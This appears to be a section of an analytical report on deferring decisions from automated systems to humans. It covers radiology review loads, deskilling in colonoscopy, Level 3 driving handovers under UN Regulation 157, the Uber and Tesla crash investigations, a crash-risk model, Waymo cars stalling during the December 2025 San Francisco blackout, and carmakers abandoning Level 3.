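Suppose the people in the opening example get 80% of the 200 hard cases right when they have enough time. Deferral then raises total accuracy from 90% to 92%. If a growing queue makes them hurry and their accuracy drops to 68%, total accuracy is 89.6%, and the operator would do better to let the model answer everything. A smaller review band would give people fewer cases and more time for each, which could preserve some of the benefit.

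Few studies have measured this effect directly. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a Lancet opinion piece by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce human oversight of medical AI to "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". The screening studies also suggest a benefit, since AI can remove a large part of the routine work.

The number of cases is a poor guide to the work that remains. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the tagged scans would cut the caseload by 59% but the reading time by only about 46%. If staff were also cut by 59%, the remaining radiologists would have less time for each remaining scan than they now spend on it.

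### Loss of skill

People who rely on a system may also get worse at working without it, which would lower h on the cases it defers. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.

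The comparison covered 1,443 examinations and was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also does not show whether the loss lasts. A prospective study is a better test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran one that considered learning as well as skill loss, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. AI does help while it is switched on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

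Deferral might affect reviewers' skill differently from this kind of assistance. Reviewers would keep practising on hard cases without a machine suggesting answers, but would see few ordinary cases to compare them with. To watch for a decline, an operator can send reviewers a small random sample of the cases the model would normally decide itself, without showing its answers. Where the true answers later become known, the operator can check whether reviewers' accuracy on these cases has changed.

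## Returning control to the driver

A driver who is reading when the car returns control has only seconds to respond, whereas a radiologist can spend another minute on a scan that software has declined to classify. At motorway speed, the car covers hundreds of metres in those seconds.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who has to watch the road and who has to act when the system reaches its limits:

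| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts at the system's limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the driver, at all times | the driver, possibly without any warning | Tesla Autopilot |
| 3 | the system | the driver, after a take-over request | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
| 4 | the system | the system | Waymo's driverless taxis |

Level 3 and Level 4 systems work only within their operational design domain, a set of conditions such as slow motorway traffic in daylight. Carmakers sell "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" systems, which cover more roads and manoeuvres than older Level 2 systems. They are still Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road throughout.

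### The safety argument for Level 3

A Level 3 car can't handle every situation. The case for letting its driver look away is that the car will return control whenever it approaches its limits. This argument has five premises:

1. The system detects that it is approaching its limits.
2. It does so early enough for a handover.
3. The driver is able to respond.
4. The driver then handles the situation better than the system would have.
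5. If nobody responds, the minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car usually stops by itself, is safer than driving on.

The minimal risk manoeuvre is a backup for a driver who doesn't respond to a takeover request. There is no similar backup for a system that fails to detect its own limits, because nothing then triggers a request or a stop.

Some of a driving system's limits are easy to detect. BMW's Level 3 system, for example, doesn't work in construction zones, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG. A car can measure the temperature with a thermometer and use a map to find where the motorway ends. Detecting that it has mistaken a pedestrian for something else is much harder, because a classifier can be confident and wrong. A carmaker can therefore show that its system hands over reliably at every listed limit without knowing how often the system misidentifies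 what is on the road.

### The take-over sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 cars and covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. A system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation calls a take-over request a "transition demand".

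The reason for the request determines when the system must issue it. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For a technical failure or an unexpected event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

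This is the sequence for a driver who never responds, with distances for a car that holds a steady 130 km/h until it starts to brake:

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears with a sound or a vibration, and the car's own screens stop showing films or games | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration | 144 m |
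| 10 s at the earliest | The minimal risk manoeuvre starts | 361 m |
| about 19 s | The car comes to a standstill | 524 m |

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres per second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. The regulation sets 4 m/s² as the target limit for braking during the manoeuvre, so stopping takes at least another 36.1²/(2 × 4) = 163 metres. At 60 km/h, the two distances are 167 metres and 35 metres. A car in a traffic jam therefore needs about 200 metres for the full sequence, compared with more than 500 metres at top speed.

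The system has to keep driving during the ten seconds. It may slow down, but it may stop only if something blocks the road or for a similar reason. The driver can therefore look around before taking the wheel, and a slow response is not dangerous in itself. After a severe failure, though, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

The ten seconds are no help with a sudden obstacle. If a load falls off a lorry 150 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h reaches it in 4.2 seconds. The United Nations rules require the system to handle such cases itself. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, and if gentler braking can't prevent a collision, it must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver. The driver of a Level 3 car is therefore responsible only for problems that leave time for a handover.

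### What the car checks about the driver

The regulation distinguishes an available driver from an attentive one. While the system is driving, it must check that the driver is available. It must issue a take-over request if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a take-over request.

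If a carmaker used these allowances in full, its car could drive on for 30 seconds after the driver fell asleep, warn for 15 seconds and wait another 10 before beginning to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The system still drives normally during this time, so the delay does harm only if a situation arises that the system can't handle.

The car would class a driver absorbed in a novel as available, because that driver still blinks and moves. But if the driver responds to a request to take over by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors. A driver can also take over by steering firmly enough to override the system.

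These checks are stricter than a sensor that detects hands on the wheel. But a camera measures only where the driver is looking, and a driver can look at the road for a second without noticing the motorcycle in the next lane.

### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Researchers usually test handovers in driving simulators. They let a simulated car drive itself, often give the participant something else to do, and measure how long the participant takes to steer, brake or switch off the automation after being asked to take over.

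Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found a mean take-over time of 2.7 seconds, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent and slower when they were holding a device such as a phone. They also responded faster if they had already been through a handover in the same experiment, so the 2.7-second mean may be too optimistic for an owner who receives a first request after months of uneventful driving.

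An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) gave 26 drivers non-urgent requests to take over on a simulated motorway at 113 km/h. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those doing another task. Under Regulation 157, a car could have begun its minimal risk manoeuvre well before the slowest drivers took over. But nobody had told them to hurry, so they may have been able to respond sooner.

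After taking hold of the wheel, drivers still need time before they drive well. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in that time. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* With the shorter warning, drivers reacted faster but generally worse.

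A fast response can therefore be a bad sign. A carmaker that judged handovers by response time alone might favour alarming warnings that make people grab the wheel before they have looked around. The findings support a long transition in which the car keeps driving, but they come from simulators, where there is no real danger and participants know that researchers are watching them.

Response times also don't show that the driver does better than the system would have. As in other kinds of deferral, a handover should be judged by comparing the two on the cases handed over. A person who has just looked up may be better than the car at following a police officer's hand signals through roadworks, but worse at staying in lane on a wet bend. To compare them, an experimenter would have to run the same situations twice, once with a handover and once with the system still in control.

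### Two kinds of crash without a failed handover

Two official investigations often cited in arguments about handovers provide evidence about hazards the system misjudged and drivers who were supposed to be watching. Neither concerned a Level 3 car whose driver ignored a request to take over.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, according to KQED's account of the preliminary findings. The system did not determine that it needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the impact, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off.

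WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that the system did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors detected her, but the software misclassified her. A take-over request can't be relied on to catch this kind of error, because the software had no early sign that it needed help.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. Uber relied on her to notice hazards herself, but she was inattentive during the same few seconds in which the driving system misjudged the hazard.

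Even a request at the moment of first detection would have left her only six seconds. That is about the median response time of the busy drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, though people tend to respond faster in an emergency. Regulation 157 also would not allow a Level 3 system on a road like this one, where pedestrians can cross.

The second investigation covered Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in these 211 crashes.

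For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In a partly different group of 135 incidents, 82% of the drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the impact. The drivers had still met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls had been too weak to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to address this.

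If a Level 3 system had recognised each hazard the moment it became visible and requested a handover, the driver would have had Regulation 157's usual ten seconds in only 19 of the 109 crashes. The car would have had to deal with most of the other hazards by itself.

NHTSA also found 55 crashes in which the driver may have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, for example by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later. Regulation 157 guards against this by requiring a deliberate action to switch the system off. It also forbids the car from changing automatically to another function that continuously controls its steering or speed.

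These counts don't measure how dangerous Autopilot is per kilometre. Investigators looked only at crashes, so the counts exclude the many occasions when a driver intervened successfully. NHTSA also warns that Tesla's records leave out many crashes, largely because the company mostly receives data when an airbag or a similar device goes off.

### A risk budget for Level 3

An example with invented figures shows how missed hazards and failed handovers combine. A Level 3 system meets 10,000 situations it can't handle. It misses 1% of them, and a fifth of those end in a crash. In the other 99%, it issues a takeover request, and 95% of drivers take over. Drivers who take over crash in 1 of every 1,000 cases. If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a crash in 1 of every 100 cases.

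| What happens | Situations | Chance of a crash | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misses the problem | 100 | 20% | 20.0 |
| The driver takes over | 9,405 | 0.1% | 9.4 |
| Nobody responds and the car stops | 495 | 1% | 5.0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 34.4 |

The system issues a request in 99% of the situations, but most of the crashes come from the other 1%, which would still cause 20 crashes even if every handover and every stop were perfect. The total would fall only to 29.9 if every driver responded, but to 24.4 if the system missed half as many problems.

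In symbols, let m be the share of situations that the system misses, x the chance that a missed one ends in a crash, and r the share of drivers who respond. Let k be the chance of a crash after a driver takes over and s the chance of one when the car stops by itself. The risk per situation is then

m × x + (1 − m) × (r × k + (1 − r) × s)

The first term is the risk from missed hazards and the second is the risk from handovers. An experiment on take-over times can improve the estimates of r and k, but not of m. To estimate m, a carmaker has to look for situations in which the system should have issued a request but didn't, such as near misses in recorded drives.

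A more cautious system would miss fewer problems but issue more unnecessary requests. With these figures, each request carries a 0.145% risk of a crash, because some drivers take over badly and some cars stop in traffic. Halving the missed problems prevents about ten crashes, but that gain disappears if it takes more than about 6,800 unnecessary requests. The real limit would probably be higher, since unnecessary handovers often happen on easy stretches of road. However, drivers who receive many false alarms may start to ignore them, which would lower r for necessary requests.

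### Whether stopping is safe

A minimal risk manoeuvre reduces risk only if standing still is safer than driving on. United Nations rules require the system to stop in the least risky place it can in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or the car's own lane. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. It may make that lane change only if doing so reduces the risk in the traffic at the time.

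The danger of stopping depends heavily on the speed of the surrounding traffic. In a jam, a car that stops with its hazard lights on mostly annoys other drivers, but on a fast motorway at night, the drivers behind may not see in time that it is stationary. Once stopped, the car may not move again until somebody drives it, so if its driver has fallen ill, it stays where it is.

Stopping may still be the best choice. If a sensor is failing and the driver is unconscious, there are no good options, but carrying on could be far worse than stopping. If the only problem is that the driver missed a request about an approaching exit, it may be safer for a capable system to continue to the next lay-by. A fixed sequence of warnings followed by a stop is easy to test, but how much it helps depends on why the system made the request.

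### Driverless cars that ask for help

A Level 4 taxi may have nobody on board who can drive, so when it is uncertain it has to proceed, stop or contact remote staff. At the robotaxi company Waymo, these staff advise the car but don't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They may also ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing, and they wait until they get it. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests came faster than the staff could answer, and some cars waited at junctions.

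In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but the total counts stops rather than cars, and that many cars can't have stalled if only 829 were in the area.

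Requests began to exceed the usual volume markedly at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The city's account, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), describes the consequences:

- A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher who had called Waymo's emergency line was still on hold about ten minutes later.
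- City dispatchers made 31 calls to that line, which took more than two and a half hours in total. One call lasted 53 minutes.
- Stalled cars blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, and one vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA cautions that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effect is hard to separate from the blackout's. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city counted at least four incidents in which workers moved one or more cars.

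The backlog doesn't explain every case. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation soon after they arrived at 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge in requests.

### Why many cars stalled together

Remote help needs few staff when cars request it at different times. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 800 cars each make one request every two hours and that a staff member takes 30 seconds to answer. Those 400 requests an hour would keep only three or four people busy, so a team of ten would rarely leave a car waiting long.

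Now suppose a blackout makes every car request help after each six minutes of driving. Ten people can still answer only 1,200 requests an hour, so each of the 800 cars gets one answer every 40 minutes. It drives for six minutes and then stands for about 34. At any moment, about 120 cars would be moving and 680 standing still. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty at any given time. At a city hearing the following month, the company declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

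Each car's request might have been sensible if it had been the only one. But every abstention adds to the same queue and the same traffic jam, so it is a mistake to treat the penalty for abstaining as constant. Level 3 cars have less of this problem because each has its own driver on board to take over.

Stalled cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, points out that staff may need to free certain cars before others can move. That is difficult if the cars and the staff treat each vehicle as independent.

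Waymo can now mark an area as being without power, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. An alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but some cars in these areas will now cross dark junctions without a human check, so the benefit depends on how often that check used to prevent a mistake.

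The San Francisco authorities want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. They also want companies to test these plans with the city. This seems reasonable, since a test with one car can't reveal a shortage that appears only when hundreds of cars need help at once.

### Level 3 in late 2026

Honda put the first approved Level 3 system on public roads in Japan in March 2021, and Mercedes was the first carmaker to sell one in Europe. German regulators approved its Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023. By late 2026, both Mercedes and BMW had stepped back from Level 3 in favour of more capable Level 2 systems:

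| Company | Level 3 system | What happened | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | Drive Pilot, up to 95 km/h in Germany and 64 km/h in the United States | absent from the revised S-Class of January 2026 | limited usefulness; separate certification in each American state |
| BMW | Personal Pilot L3, up to 60 km/h | dropped from the revised 7 Series in spring 2026 | limited customer benefit; weak demand |
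| Stellantis | part of STLA AutoDrive | shelved before it went on sale | cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand |

Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, acknowledged in November 2026 that the company's early Level 3 system had limited practical use, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The system worked only in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, and on roads that Mercedes had mapped in detail. It cost German buyers between €5,000 and €9,000. Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and expects to mass-produce Level 4 cars after 2030. WardsAuto adds that, for the American market, the company cited the difficulty of certifying the system state by state.

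BMW introduced its system in March 2024 and charged €6,000 for it, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The company is still developing the technology, Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes and BMW both appear to consider the technology expensive and usable in only a few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

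None of these reasons is that Level 3 was found to be unsafe, but safety does affect the business case indirectly. The carmaker takes on part of the responsibility for the driving, so it has to pay for backup systems, more testing and greater legal risk, as 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) explains. The narrow conditions also make it easier to argue that the system is safe. In a traffic jam there are no pedestrians to miss, the car travels less than 170 metres in ten seconds, and stopping in lane is relatively harmless. But buyers saw too little benefit in those conditions to pay for the system.

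The Level 2 systems that replace them work on many more roads, including city streets. Mercedes' version can change lanes, turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and remains responsible. This design doesn't need a timely take-over request, but it assumes that people will pay attention to a car that nearly always drives well by itself. NHTSA's findings on Autopilot are a reason to test that assumption as carefully as the handover, although newer systems may monitor drivers better than Autopilot did before its recall.

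Other companies are still moving towards Level 3. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. In December 2025 China's industry ministry gave its first two conditional approvals for Level 3 cars. Changan's car may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand may do so at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Designated operators run these cars in a trial that could produce the records needed for the risk budget: how often the system requests a handover, how drivers respond, and which hazards it misses without requesting one.
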